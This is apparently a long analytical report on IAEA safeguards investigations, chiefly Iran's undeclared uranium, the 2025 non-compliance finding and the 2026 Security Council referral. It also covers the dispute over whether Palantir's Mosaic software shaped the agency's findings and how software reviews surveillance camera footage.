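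The reactor's purpose also remains unclear. Grossi called the design very efficient at producing material for weapons, but added that "intentions cannot be judged". *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* (Zappei, 2026) reports that Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, saw "no evidence of any weapons programme" in Syria and suggested that the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea. When the Board closed the case, the agency was still waiting for some sample results, and Grossi had no mandate to investigate North Korea's role. In *Syria* (2026), Britain's representative, Farrey, asked for further updates on where the uranium had come from.

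## Iran: from unexplained uranium traces to referral to the Security Council

The Secretariat had to judge what a destroyed building in Syria had been, and in Iran it had to explain uranium particles found at places where the government denied that any nuclear work had taken place. Its evidence in Iran came from samples, photographs and documents. The Board found Iran in non-compliance over this investigation on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked the next day, and inspectors could no longer gather evidence, so the agency soon lost track of declared uranium that it had been measuring for years.

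### The findings of 2005 and 2015

The Board first found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, after Iran had hidden enrichment and other nuclear work for many years. It reported the case to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions followed. The agency also investigated whether Iran had worked on a weapon. In December 2015, after Iran had agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme, the Director General gave the Board a final assessment. He reported that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003 and had carried out some activities later, but that this work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. He had no credible indications of such work after 2009. The Board responded with a resolution that "closes the Board's consideration of this item", a phrase that Iran still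 cites.

New information reopened the subject. In 2018, Israel took an archive on Iran's past nuclear work from a Tehran warehouse, and the agency later obtained it. By 2019 the agency had questions about four places Iran had never declared. Iran was provisionally applying its additional protocol, so inspectors could visit three of them in 2019 and 2020 and take swipe samples. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

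In November 2024, the Board asked Director General Rafael Grossi for a "comprehensive and updated assessment" based on all available information. He responded with the report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, dated 31 May 2025 and usually cited as GOV/2025/25.

### Lavisan-Shian and the missing uranium metal

Lavisan-Shian, in Tehran, had housed research institutes with military links. Iran demolished the buildings and cleared the ground in 2003 and 2004, so the agency saw no value in taking samples there in 2020. The agency's account of the site relies mainly on documents, photographs and video.

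From these, the Secretariat assessed that in 2003 workers drilled and processed natural uranium metal at least twice to make explosively driven neutron sources. Such a device contains a little uranium and releases neutrons when a shock wave compresses it. In a weapon, these neutrons start the chain reaction. The Secretariat also assessed that Iran had tested the devices in small implosion systems on 15 February and 3 July 2003. A few months before GOV/2025/25, the IAEA (2025) had described the drilling of a uranium disc and the chemical processing of the metal flakes. The later report added the assessment that the metal was for neutron sources.

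Inspectors looked for the disc in 2020 and 2021 at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratories in Tehran, where the Secretariat believes Iran made the metal. They did not find it, but Iran could have melted it down and mixed it with declared metal. In March 2022, with no answers from Iran and no other way to check, Grossi reported that the issue was "no longer outstanding at this stage". The Secretariat later explained that this did not mean "resolved".

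In its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran objected that the agency had closed the Lavisan-Shian issue in 2004 and that the Board had closed it again in 2015. Iran added that the agency had never shown it any document supporting the claim about neutron sources.

The agency had firmer evidence that uranium was missing from the laboratory's accounts. Iran had made uranium metal there between 1995 and 2000 but declared the experiments only in 2003. Inspectors could not accurately measure the uranium in the waste, so they relied on Iran's figure. In 2022, Iran dissolved the waste and leftover metal, which it said contained 302.7 kg of natural uranium, at a conversion plant in Isfahan. Inspectors could then measure the uranium in solution, and they found more in the tank than Iran said it had sent.

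An isotope showed where the uranium had come from. The laboratory had used imported material with a known trace of uranium-236, which is almost absent from natural uranium. The share in the tank was lower than expected, so other uranium must have diluted it. If the added uranium contained no uranium-236, the calculation is simple:

uranium from the laboratory = uranium in the tank × (uranium-236 share in the tank ÷ uranium-236 share in the laboratory's material)

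As an example with invented figures, suppose Iran declares 100 kg from the laboratory and inspectors find 105 kg in the tank. If the uranium-236 share in the tank is 80% of the laboratory's level, only 84 kg came from the laboratory. The other 21 kg came from elsewhere, and 16 kg of the declared uranium is missing.

Iran replied that the tank had contained residue from earlier use. This could explain the extra uranium, but it would also mean less had come from the laboratory. In February 2024, Iran corrected its accounts for the conversion plant, and the agency accepted the correction. But Iran refused to accept what the correction implied for the laboratory, and withdrew the corrected accounts that October.

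Iran also argued that nothing could be missing because the agency had kept the laboratory's material under seal since 2003. A seal can show that nobody removed uranium after inspectors applied it, but not that the waste originally contained the declared amount. The Secretariat therefore traced the gap to Iran's 2003 declaration. It judged the gap far larger than measurement error, and inferred that Iran had possessed more undeclared metal than the roughly 10 kg the agency had linked to Lavisan-Shian.

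Another laboratory with the samples could repeat this work, as in the North Korean case. But isotopes cannot show what happened to the missing metal, so the Secretariat had to rely on the documents and images as evidence of the metal's use in neutron sources.

### Marivan: photographs of explosive tests

Marivan, near the town of Abadeh, consisted of an explosives test area and a support area. The agency located the site by matching the mountains in ground photographs to commercial satellite images, and inspectors confirmed the match when they visited in August 2020. The match shows where the photographs were taken, but not when they were taken or what the equipment in them was for.

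The Secretariat assessed that Iran had carried out several explosive tests there in 2003. Four used full-scale hemispherical implosion systems, in which explosives drive a shock wave inwards. Iran had also tested blast shielding for neutron detectors, to prepare for later tests that might have involved nuclear material. The Secretariat said it did not know whether those later tests had taken place.

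Samples from the support area contained particles of depleted uranium. Iran suggested that they came from mining by another country in the 1960s and 1970s. The Secretariat noted that depleted uranium could also be used in neutron sources. In May 2023, it stopped treating the particles as an outstanding issue. Iran described a bunker at the test area as protection for crews disposing of old munitions. The Secretariat found this explanation not technically credible, because crews at a large outdoor range need only stand far enough away. That is an engineering judgement that another expert could dispute, and it is less conclusive than an isotope measurement.

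The two sides also disagree about why buildings in the support area were demolished. The work began in July 2019, immediately after the agency told Iran what it had found at another site. The agency called the demolition consistent with "sanitization", meaning the removal of evidence. Iran blamed people scavenging for scrap metal, and claimed that a senior agency official had agreed during a visit that it was not sanitization.

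### Varamin: a plant or a sodium sulphate works

The Secretariat assessed that Varamin was a pilot plant used between 1999 and 2003 to convert uranium ore into uranium oxide, and possibly to make small amounts of the compounds used for enrichment. Inspectors found man-made particles of natural uranium there in 2020. The agency also had information about how workers had dismantled the plant, including how they had sorted 13 shipping containers into five "essential" and eight "non-essential".

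Iran first suggested sabotage but offered no proof. It later said that the site had produced sodium sulphate, an ordinary industrial chemical. The Secretariat compared this account with its samples, satellite images and other information, and found no support for it. Iran answered that failing to find sodium sulphate does not prove that none was made. This is a fair point, because Iran had largely cleared the site 16 years before the sampling, but it does not explain the uranium. Iran also complained that the agency had listed the conversion equipment in GOV/2025/25 without first asking Iran about it.

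### Turquzabad: a scrapyard with the wrong particles

Turquzabad is a storage site in Tehran that came to public attention in September 2018. The agency could not confirm the allegations about the site at first and did not raise them with Iran. Satellite images then showed containers leaving and freshly scraped ground. In February 2019, inspectors took samples and found processed natural uranium. Further analysis found low-enriched uranium, with some particles enriched to as much as 18%.

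Iran called Turquzabad a scrapyard and suggested that a piece of equipment from a declared uranium plant near Bandar Abbas had ended up there. The agency tested this by taking samples at the plant. The plant's uranium contained characteristic impurities that the particles from Turquzabad lacked, so the Secretariat rejected the explanation.

The IAEA later found that other particles at Turquzabad had the same proportions of uranium-234 and uranium-236 as the material from the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratories. The Secretariat acknowledged that it had told Iran about this match only recently and that Iran might need more time to answer. Iran denied having received the information.

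On 28 May 2025, three days before the date of the report, Iran alleged that a network of Iranians and foreigners had planted uranium at Varamin and Turquzabad as sabotage. It supported this with official documents, material from Western media and printouts of two emails. The agency asked whether security cameras at Turquzabad had recorded anything. Iran had earlier said it installed the cameras only after the site became public, but the agency replied that photographs, including some from Iranian media, showed them there before then. Iran denies that such photographs exist and complains that the agency never showed them to it.

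The isotopes make sabotage harder to believe. Saboteurs would have had to obtain uranium from the laboratory or from the same foreign supply years before the agency announced any match. A well-informed intelligence service could still have done this, but Iran offered no evidence that anyone had obtained such material.

The Secretariat assessed that Turquzabad had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both from 2009 until 2018, when some containers may have been removed intact. It did not know where their contents had gone.

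### What the wording conveys

GOV/2025/25 contains no scale of probability like the one that "very likely" suggested in the Syrian case. The choice of verb still shows how far each statement goes beyond a measurement:

| Wording | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Man-made uranium particles at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad | Laboratory analysis |
| Assesses | Varamin was a pilot conversion plant | Inference from samples, images and documents |
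| Not technically credible | Equipment from Bandar Abbas contaminated Turquzabad | A test of Iran's explanation |
| Concludes | Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations | The assessments and the lack of credible answers |
| Cannot determine | Whether the material was used up, mixed with declared material or kept outside safeguards | Missing information |
| No assessment | The origin of the particles enriched to up to 18% | Too little information to judge |
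| No credible indications | A similar undeclared programme today | No evidence found |

The Secretariat uses the word "assesses" for inferences of very different strength. It uses it both for its conclusion about the origin of the Turquzabad particles, which isotopic evidence supports, and for its conclusion about the purpose of tests known mostly from documents. A governor has to read the paragraphs behind each assessment to see how strong it is.

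The Secretariat's two conclusions covered different sets of locations. It concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" until the early 2000s. Its conclusion about undeclared nuclear material covered Turquzabad instead of Marivan. In his statement to the Board on 9 June, published by the IAEA (2025), Grossi named Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad and then applied both conclusions to "these three locations". A governor who relied on the speech would have heard a broader claim about Marivan than the written report supported.

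Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) thought the Secretariat had been too cautious. In *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, they regretted that it did not name the Amad Plan, Iran's weapons programme of the early 2000s, or assess about 15 other sites connected with the plan. They also considered the word "structured" misleading, because in their view the weapons work continued after 2003 in a reduced and better hidden form.

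### How the Board turned the report into a finding

On 12 June 2025, the Board adopted a resolution by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The Secretariat had left the Board to decide whether the facts amounted to non-compliance, as it had in its other recent reports.

The Board found that Iran's "many failures to uphold its obligations since 2019" to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance. Separately, citing Article 19 of Iran's agreement, it found that inspectors could not confirm the absence of diversion. The Board did not find that Iran had tested parts of a weapon, and it did not need to decide what the explosions at Marivan were for.

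This resembles the North Korean decision of 1993, in which the Board also relied on a refusal to cooperate. But North Korea had openly barred inspectors from two sites, whereas Iran had eventually let them in and offered explanations for some of the findings. The finding against Iran therefore depended more on the Secretariat's judgement that those explanations were inadequate. In the preamble (IAEA, 2025), the Board cited Iran's repeated failure to give "technically credible explanations" for the particles. In wording the finding, the Board also treated it as settled that undeclared material and activities had existed.

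The Secretariat had listed other obstacles, including the clearing of sites and Iran's withdrawal of accreditation from experienced inspectors. It also accused Iran of collecting and analysing highly confidential agency documents. Iran called that accusation slander and asked for proof. It defended the withdrawals as a right under Article 9 of its agreement and pointed out that the agency's Iran office still had 125 inspectors.

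### Who has to explain the traces

The Secretariat holds that Iran has a legal duty to answer questions about possible undeclared material. It cites Article 2 of the safeguards agreement, which entitles the agency to apply safeguards to all nuclear material, Article 3, which requires cooperation, and Article 8, which requires Iran to supply information about its material. Iran maintains that the agency's questions lacked the necessary detail and supporting documents, and that Iran therefore admitted inspectors voluntarily.

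Inspectors who find man-made uranium at an undeclared site can reasonably ask the state first, because the state controls the site and can produce the records or witnesses. Without a duty to answer, it could defeat an investigation by staying silent. The case for asking the state first is weaker when the question comes from a document supplied by a hostile government, because a state cannot easily prove that an event described in a forged document did not happen, especially if it has not seen the document.

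The Secretariat partly addressed this difficulty by giving Iran photographs of Marivan and its technical assessment of Lavisan-Shian, and by testing several of Iran's explanations in the field. But it also cited Iran's silence as one reason for concluding that the locations belonged to a structured programme. A refusal to answer is good evidence of poor cooperation and leaves the agency unable to verify. It is much weaker evidence of what happened in 2003, because a government might also stay silent to protect conventional military secrets or because it rejects the investigation.

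### Iran's case against the finding

Iran argues first that no Director General has ever reported a diversion of nuclear material in Iran. Even for 2024, the agency's annual conclusion was that Iran's declared material had stayed in peaceful use. The Secretariat also had no credible indications of a current undeclared programme of the earlier kind. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* called this finding critical and noted that US intelligence supported it.

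The amounts were also small. A significant quantity of natural uranium is 10 tonnes, so the 10 kg or so linked to Lavisan-Shian is about a thousandth of that. South Korea had failed to report about 154 kg of natural uranium metal, and the Board made no finding against it. Iran has good reason to ask why a small quantity from two decades ago counted for more in its case. The best answer is that South Korea admitted its work and corrected its declarations, and the agency did not link its metal to weapon components. Paragraph 19 of the model agreement also does not require proof of diversion.

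Iran also objects that the Board closed these matters in 2015. The Board did end its consideration of the item, and the Secretariat told governors that Lavisan-Shian and Marivan were no longer outstanding, then returned to both in 2025. But the agency collected the particles in 2019 and 2020 and measured the dissolved uranium in 2022, so the Board could not have assessed this evidence in 2015. The final assessment had already described a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, so the main addition in 2025 was the conclusion that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material.

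Iran argues that the entire case rests on fabrications by Israel, which is outside the NPT, has attacked Iranian facilities and has killed Iranian scientists. This objection is stronger for some locations than for others. Much of the case concerning Lavisan-Shian and Marivan does depend on documents and images from third parties, but the agency had its own measurements at Turquzabad and for the laboratory's uranium accounts. Someone who discarded everything from Israel would still have to explain the particles and the missing uranium, but would know far less about what Iran had done with them.

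Finally, Iran blames political pressure. Britain, France, Germany and the United States sponsored the November 2024 resolution that requested the assessment. Days before, the agency had confirmed that Iran was preparing to stop adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60%, a step Iran reversed after the sponsors submitted their draft. Some critics went further and alleged that software had produced the 2025 finding. In the blog post *Iran response to IAEA board report* (2025), a long-standing safeguards staff member and consultant found the charge that the department was politicised painful and unjustified, but conceded that some of Iran's points "ring true". Political pressure cannot change the isotopes in a sample, but it can determine when the Board asks for a report and which questions it asks, and it may affect how much doubt governments will tolerate.

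### Whether the agency exceeded its mandate

Dan Joyner, an American law professor, raised a more basic objection during the earlier investigation of Iran. He argues that a comprehensive safeguards agreement lets the agency verify that declared material stays in peaceful use, but gives it no general authority to judge whether the declaration is complete. He also argues that the agency may not investigate weapons research that involves no nuclear material. In his view, much of the case against Iran lies outside the agency's powers, however good the evidence is.

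Laura Rockwood, a former senior IAEA lawyer, replies that the IAEA's authority to check completeness comes from the agreement itself. She relies on the word "all" in paragraph 2 of the model text, which became Article 2 of Iran's agreement. Without that word, a state could escape safeguards by leaving material out of its declaration. The IAEA takes the same position in GOV/2025/25 and cites Board decisions going back to the early 1990s. Iran's agreement dates from 1974, so a supporter of Joyner could object that the Board cannot enlarge a treaty by later decisions. Rockwood answers that the Board was confirming a power the text had contained from the start.

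Her reading fits the text better, because Article 2 does not limit the agency's right to declared material. Joyner's second objection is harder to dismiss in the case of Marivan, where the agency described explosive tests without establishing that they had used nuclear material. The Secretariat justified its interest by citing the neutron sources and the planned tests, which could have contained uranium. It did not include Marivan in its conclusion about undeclared nuclear material. The agency thus treated weapons research as a lead for finding nuclear material, which is narrower than claiming a right to police all weapons research.

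### When inspectors could no longer check

The attacks of June 2025 created a problem that Joyner's objections don't apply to, because it concerned material Iran had declared. Before the attacks, the agency estimated Iran's total stock of enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kg. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, and had estimated the remaining 8 kg from Iran's information and past operating records. These figures were unusually good, but they described the stock on 13 June 2025, and no later calculation could show where the uranium had gone.

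In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran declared the agreement terminated on 20 November, the day the Board adopted a new resolution demanding information about the stockpile. In January 2026, the agency warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that nobody had diverted declared material. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the agency stopped its verification work again.

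The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Director General's June report, reports that inspectors had recently visited only the three units of the Bushehr nuclear power plant, out of Iran's 22 declared facilities. The agency could still use satellite images, which showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The images could justify a request for access but could not show what the vehicles carried.

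The findings "this explanation is not credible" and "we can no longer verify" require different evidence. To support the first, the Secretariat must show why Iran's account conflicts with the evidence, for example by comparing impurities in two sets of particles. Iran can respond by challenging the samples or offering another explanation. The second requires only a record of what inspectors could not see, and it would be true even if all the uranium were still in its containers. Iran can respond by granting access.

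The causes differ too. After the September 2026 resolution, Iran's foreign ministry blamed the alleged non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). This is a serious explanation for the loss of access, since bombed sites may be dangerous and inspections could reveal where surviving material is. It does not explain the June 2025 finding, which came before the attacks and concerned Iran's conduct from 2019 onwards.

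The danger does not fully explain the gaps in inspection and reporting since then. Ten declared facilities besides Bushehr escaped damage in June 2025, but inspectors had not recently visited them either. Iran also owed the agency a written report on the damaged facilities and their material, and preparing it would not have required anyone to enter them. Iran Daily printed a legal argument that the safeguards agreement made no specific provision for wartime, but Grossi has rejected any suspension of safeguards.

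### The referral and the November 2026 report

On 9 September 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to have Grossi report Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran's ambassador told the governors that safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the referral had no legal basis. The Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto its resolutions.

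The referral covered both problems, but news accounts differ on its grounds. ABC News attributed it to Iran's failure to cooperate in the investigation of uranium traces. The Arms Control Association emphasised the closed facilities and dated the finding of non-compliance to June 2026, although the Board had made it a year earlier, before the bombing. Readers of the Association's account could easily conclude that Iran's only offence was keeping inspectors out of bombed buildings.

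Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). His confidential report of 13 November recorded no breakthrough. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) quotes Iran as refusing to discuss inspections while the American president threatened further attacks. Iran also worried about confidentiality after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Iran promised to resume full safeguards once legal and practical conditions allowed.

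The agency normally verifies such highly enriched uranium every month. It now called the lack of information "a matter of proliferation concern" and suggested that Iran consider gradual technical measures to bring inspectors back. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

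The agency was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the attacks began. According to the report quoted by Reuters, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

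## The claim that software produced the 2025 finding on Iran

Iran's government responded to the May 2025 report by challenging the documents behind it. After the Israeli attack in June, several writers instead claimed that the case against Iran came from Mosaic, which they described as an artificial intelligence platform from Palantir. Palantir is an American data-analysis company that works for the US and Israeli militaries. The published evidence contradicts the writers' main claim, but it cannot rule out that software influenced which documents the agency's analysts read.

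### What Mosaic is

Mosaic, short for Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology, was a project to replace the safeguards department's computer systems. Abazi and Coyne (2018), in *The Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)*, describe a move from 20-year-old mainframe technology to custom-built applications. The project began in 2015, and the IAEA (2019) told the Board that it had finished on schedule on 15 May 2018. The IAEA (2018) announced that the project had cost €41 million and that 150 in-house staff had developed more than 20 applications.

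Much of this software does routine work. Inspectors use it to plan visits, write reports and retrieve old files, and specialists can analyse a state's declarations as soon as they arrive.

The Collaborative Analysis Platform, which staff use to search and compare information from many sources, is the application most relevant to the allegation. *Data Fusion at Scale*, by Claude, Coyne and Calle (2017), presents it as a response to the growing volume of data facing the groups that evaluate each state. Iancu, Wilson and colleagues, also at the IAEA, explain how staff can use it to find potentially undeclared nuclear activities. By 2024, the agency was also developing machine-learning tools to classify open-source items and assess their relevance, according to *The IAEA’s Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges*, by Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude (2024).

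Analysts need this help because there is so much material. The agency once collected tens of thousands of open-source items a year, but by 2018 it was collecting 140 million. If each item took one minute to read and each reader worked 1,700 hours a year, the agency would need nearly 1,400 people to read them all, so software has to do most of the sorting.

### What Palantir supplied

The IAEA did not mention Palantir in its 2018 announcement. The company's role became widely known through Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018), which drew on IAEA documents and officials familiar with the system. Palantir had spent years adapting its predictive-policing software for the agency. The resulting tool was "at the analytical core" of Mosaic and used databases to map links between people, places and nuclear material. It also helped the agency plan and justify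 unscheduled inspections. The agency had carried out 60 of these in Iran since 2016.

Palantir supplied an important part of Mosaic, but IAEA staff developed much of the rest. Bloomberg's figure of $50 million roughly equals the agency's €41 million, so it appears to be the cost of the whole project, not Palantir's fee. The article dates from 2018, so it cannot show whether the agency was still using Palantir's software in 2025.

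Bloomberg's sources were already worried about false data. Israel had just announced that it had taken Iran's nuclear archive, and Bloomberg expected the agency to assess the files with Palantir's tool. Andreas Persbo, who ran the verification organisation Vertic, said that users who entered a false assumption would "end up convincing" themselves "that shadows are real." Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group warned that even a little false information could trigger many unnecessary inspections.

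### The allegation and its evidence

Alastair Crooke, a former British intelligence officer, made the claim on 20 June 2025 in an essay republished as TRANSCEND Media Service's *The Key Nuclear Allegation That Started the Iran-Israeli War* (2025). He wrote that the basis for the Board's resolution had reportedly come from IAEA software rather than an intelligence service. He quoted a post by the newsletter DD Geopolitics claiming that Mosaic's data "shaped the May 31 report, flagging anomalies at Fordow and Lavisan-Shian". He said the algorithm infers "hostile intent" from indirect signs such as metadata and patterns of behaviour, and so risks mistaking a correlation for malice.

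Other writers made different versions of the claim. The journalist Klarenberg considered it "highly probable" that corrupted data, including the Israeli archive, had triggered unjustified inspections. Mona Ali Khalil, a former senior legal officer at the IAEA, wrote more cautiously in PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025) that Palantir had "apparently" played a role in the report. Byline Times' *Palantir's Double Conflict of Interest in the War Against Iran* (2026) added that Mosaic had flagged a surge of enriched uranium between 6 and 12 June 2025, and that this had reportedly formed the basis of Israel's intelligence.

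Some of these claims conflict with the dates or places involved. The agency's report is dated 31 May, so a surge flagged in June could not have shaped it. DD Geopolitics dated the Board's resolution to 6 June, six days too early. Fordow is an enrichment plant that Iran had declared, so it was not among the four undeclared locations in the investigation.

Much of what these writers say about the software comes from Bloomberg's article, sometimes with important changes. Bloomberg counted 60 unscheduled inspections, but Crooke wrote that Mosaic had helped cast suspicion on more than 60 sites. Klarenberg attributed Vaez's warning to a negotiator of the 2015 nuclear deal. Crooke, Klarenberg and Khalil present no Mosaic output on the four locations and no witness who saw the software shape the report. Crooke mentions leaked documents that, according to Iran, show Grossi sharing Mosaic's output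 with Israel. Even if the documents are genuine, they would be evidence of a breach of confidentiality, not of how the agency reached its findings.

The argument that Palantir has a conflict of interest is stronger. Khalil notes that the company announced a strategic partnership with Israel's defence ministry in January 2024. According to Byline Times, Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale called for strikes on Iran's nuclear sites during the June 2025 war. The IAEA says it keeps confidential safeguards data in a separate computer environment, which partly addresses the risk of leaks. A state under investigation could still reasonably object to the agency analysing its files with software from a company allied with its enemies.

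### What Grossi denied

At a press conference at the UN on 29 October 2025, a journalist from Iran's state news agency suggested to Grossi that his report had led to a war. Grossi "vigorously" rejected this and said the report contained "nothing fundamentally different" from what the IAEA had been reporting for years, according to UNifeed's *UN / IAEA GROSSI PRESSER* (2025). His answer was about the report's consequences, not about software.

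Grossi addressed artificial intelligence in an interview with France 24 in early November. *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons* (Iran International, 2025) quotes him as saying that "our findings are made by human inspectors, not machines". France 24's own report, *'We must return to diplomacy'* (Le Masurier, Falk and Schaeffner, 2025), has "our conclusions" instead of "our findings". According to that report, he acknowledged that the agency uses AI to help process some data, but denied that it uses AI to judge compliance and also denied speculation about the use of predictive programs like "Palantir's Mosaic".

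If Grossi meant that the agency does not use Mosaic at all, his denial is hard to believe, because the project supplied the safeguards department's basic working software. The narrower denial, that software does not judge compliance, fits what the agency has published.

The agency had discussed this limit with 30 outside experts at a workshop in Vienna in January 2025. According to the workshop summary, the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), AI already helps staff find relevant open-source information and review surveillance footage, but it cannot replace analysts and inspectors "nor recommend safeguards conclusions". The summary was meant to inform internal guidelines, and under its disclaimer, the participants are responsible for the views in it. It is therefore advice to the agency, and a state could not invoke it as a rule.

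Even if the agency followed this advice strictly, software could still affect a conclusion by selecting what people read. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 documents mention a suspicious site and a program passes the 200 it ranks highest to an analyst. Eight of the 10,000 support the state's explanation, but they are in a language the program handles badly, and only one is among the 200. The analyst could read all 200 carefully and draw an honest conclusion from one-sided evidence. Grossi's statement that people draw the conclusions would still be true.

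### Which findings software could have influenced

The findings in the May 2025 report differ in how much they depend on this kind of selection:

| Finding | Main evidence | Possible influence of software |
|---|---|---|
| Man-made uranium at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan | Swipe samples from site visits in 2019 and 2020 | The choice of places to visit |
| Uranium missing from the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratories' accounts | Measurements of dissolved uranium in 2022 | Little, beyond routine record-keeping |
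| Containers moved from Varamin to Turquzabad | Satellite imagery and other information | Which images and records analysts compared |
| Neutron sources at Lavisan-Shian and explosive tests at Marivan | Documents, photographs and video | Which items analysts saw and how they linked them |
| No credible indications of a similar programme today | A search of all available information | What the search missed |

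The measurements are the strongest evidence against the allegation. Software may have helped choose where inspectors went, but it could not have produced the uranium found on their swipes. If a program had sent them to a warehouse that had never held nuclear material, the samples would normally have come back clean. Turquzabad was also publicly known as a suspected site before inspectors sampled it, so the agency did not need an algorithm to identify it.

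The Board also relied on Iran's poor cooperation, as shown by years of questions, visits and replies. Iran can argue that the Secretariat judged its replies unfairly, but people on the Secretariat's staff had to decide whether those replies were credible.

The report also concluded that there were no credible indications of a similar undeclared programme today, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it came from an algorithm designed to detect hostile intent. On 17 June 2025, after the attack, Grossi said that the agency had no evidence of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Crooke and Klarenberg present this as a concession, but the report had reached a similar conclusion before the attack.

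The critics' concern is more plausible for Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and the container movements. Outsiders can't see which documents the agency rejected or never looked at. The Permanent Mission of Iran complained that the agency relied on a "single poor-quality satellite image" to link the containers at Varamin with Turquzabad. Analysts may well have used the Collaborative Analysis Platform to connect such items, since that is its purpose. But they could have selected the same documents by hand, and either way the documents came from a government hostile to Iran.

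In its comments on the four locations, Iran objected to the Israeli documents and photographs but did not blame software. Iran had good reason to raise the issue if it knew how the agency used its tools, but it may not have known, so this is only weak evidence against the allegation.

### Why the agency cannot fully disprove the claim

To rule out any influence by the software, the IAEA would have to show how each piece of evidence reached the people who evaluated Iran. Its confidentiality obligations forbid this, and other governments might stop sharing information if the agency disclosed it. A list of the agency's searches would also help a state with a secret programme work out what to hide.

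Critics can therefore always claim that the decisive output is in a file that outsiders may not read. This secrecy is not evidence for their claim, but it would hide a real mistake, even from the governors.

The agency could make its denial testable by recording its use of software during each evaluation. For every assessment, a useful record would contain:

- each piece of evidence, who supplied it and how staff first came across it
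- the program and version, the search terms and settings, and the full ranked results, including items below the cut-off
- the people who reviewed the results, what they rejected and why
- the time of each entry, sealed so that nobody could change it later without leaving a trace

Independent auditors with access to the files could then remove every item that staff had found only through automated ranking and check whether the assessment still held. The finding of uranium at Turquzabad would presumably hold, but the outcome for Marivan is harder to predict. A second group could also evaluate the original information without the ranking tool. The auditors could publish the result without revealing the evidence.

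Checking what the software had left out would be harder. Suppose auditors read a random sample of 300 items the program had rejected and found nothing relevant. They could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rejected items were relevant. But 1% of 140 million is 1.4 million. This check could therefore expose a badly faulty filter, but it would probably miss a few crucial documents.

The experts at the January 2025 workshop recommended auditing, documentation and rigorous validation, especially where people cannot fully explain a system's output. The summary does not specify what the agency should record. A record of the 2025 report compiled now would probably not persuade the critics, because the agency would be choosing what to include after the dispute began.

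## Machine review of surveillance camera footage

Reviewing surveillance footage is a simpler case of software choosing what people look at. The agency keeps the footage, so an inspector can always go back to a picture the software did not select. But the cameras take tens of millions of pictures a year, and the agency uses the software so that inspectors don't have to open most of them.

### What the cameras record

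The agency points its cameras at places where nuclear material is stored or moved. A typical camera overlooks the pond where a reactor's spent fuel cools, or the crane that lifts the fuel out in a heavy shielded container called a cask. It takes still pictures at a set interval, day and night.

The footage saves inspectors from remeasuring the same material on every visit. If they counted 400 fuel assemblies in a pond in March, and the pictures show that nothing has left since, they have good reason to believe that 400 are still there in September. Safeguards staff call this continuity of knowledge. The IAEA also uses the cameras to verify that nobody has misused the facility.

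The interval between pictures has to be shorter than the time a removal would take. If workers need an hour to lift a cask out and drive it away, a camera that takes a picture every ten minutes should photograph the cask about six times.

Reviewers compare the pictures with what the state declared. If it declared three cask transfers in May, they look for those three and for any sign of a fourth. The IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop* (2020) describes this work as important but tedious, because most footage is static and relevant events are rare. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, has the same problem. Its inspectors go through thousands of hours of footage in a review room in Luxembourg, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026).

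### From motion detection to trained models

For more than two decades, inspectorates reviewed footage with a program called GARS, which has become hard to maintain. In 2021, staff of the IAEA and the European Commission presented its successor in *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*.

Reviewers have usually been helped by motion detection software, which compares each picture with the one before and flags it if enough pixels have changed in an area the reviewer has marked, such as the gate of a pond. Anyone with the two pictures can repeat the comparison. But a passing worker, a shadow or a flickering lamp can also change enough pixels to trigger a flag.

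A trained model instead detects particular objects. Developers give it pictures that people have labelled "cask" or "no cask", and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. The model then gives each new picture a score, and the software flags pictures that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold detects more casks but also raises more false alarms.

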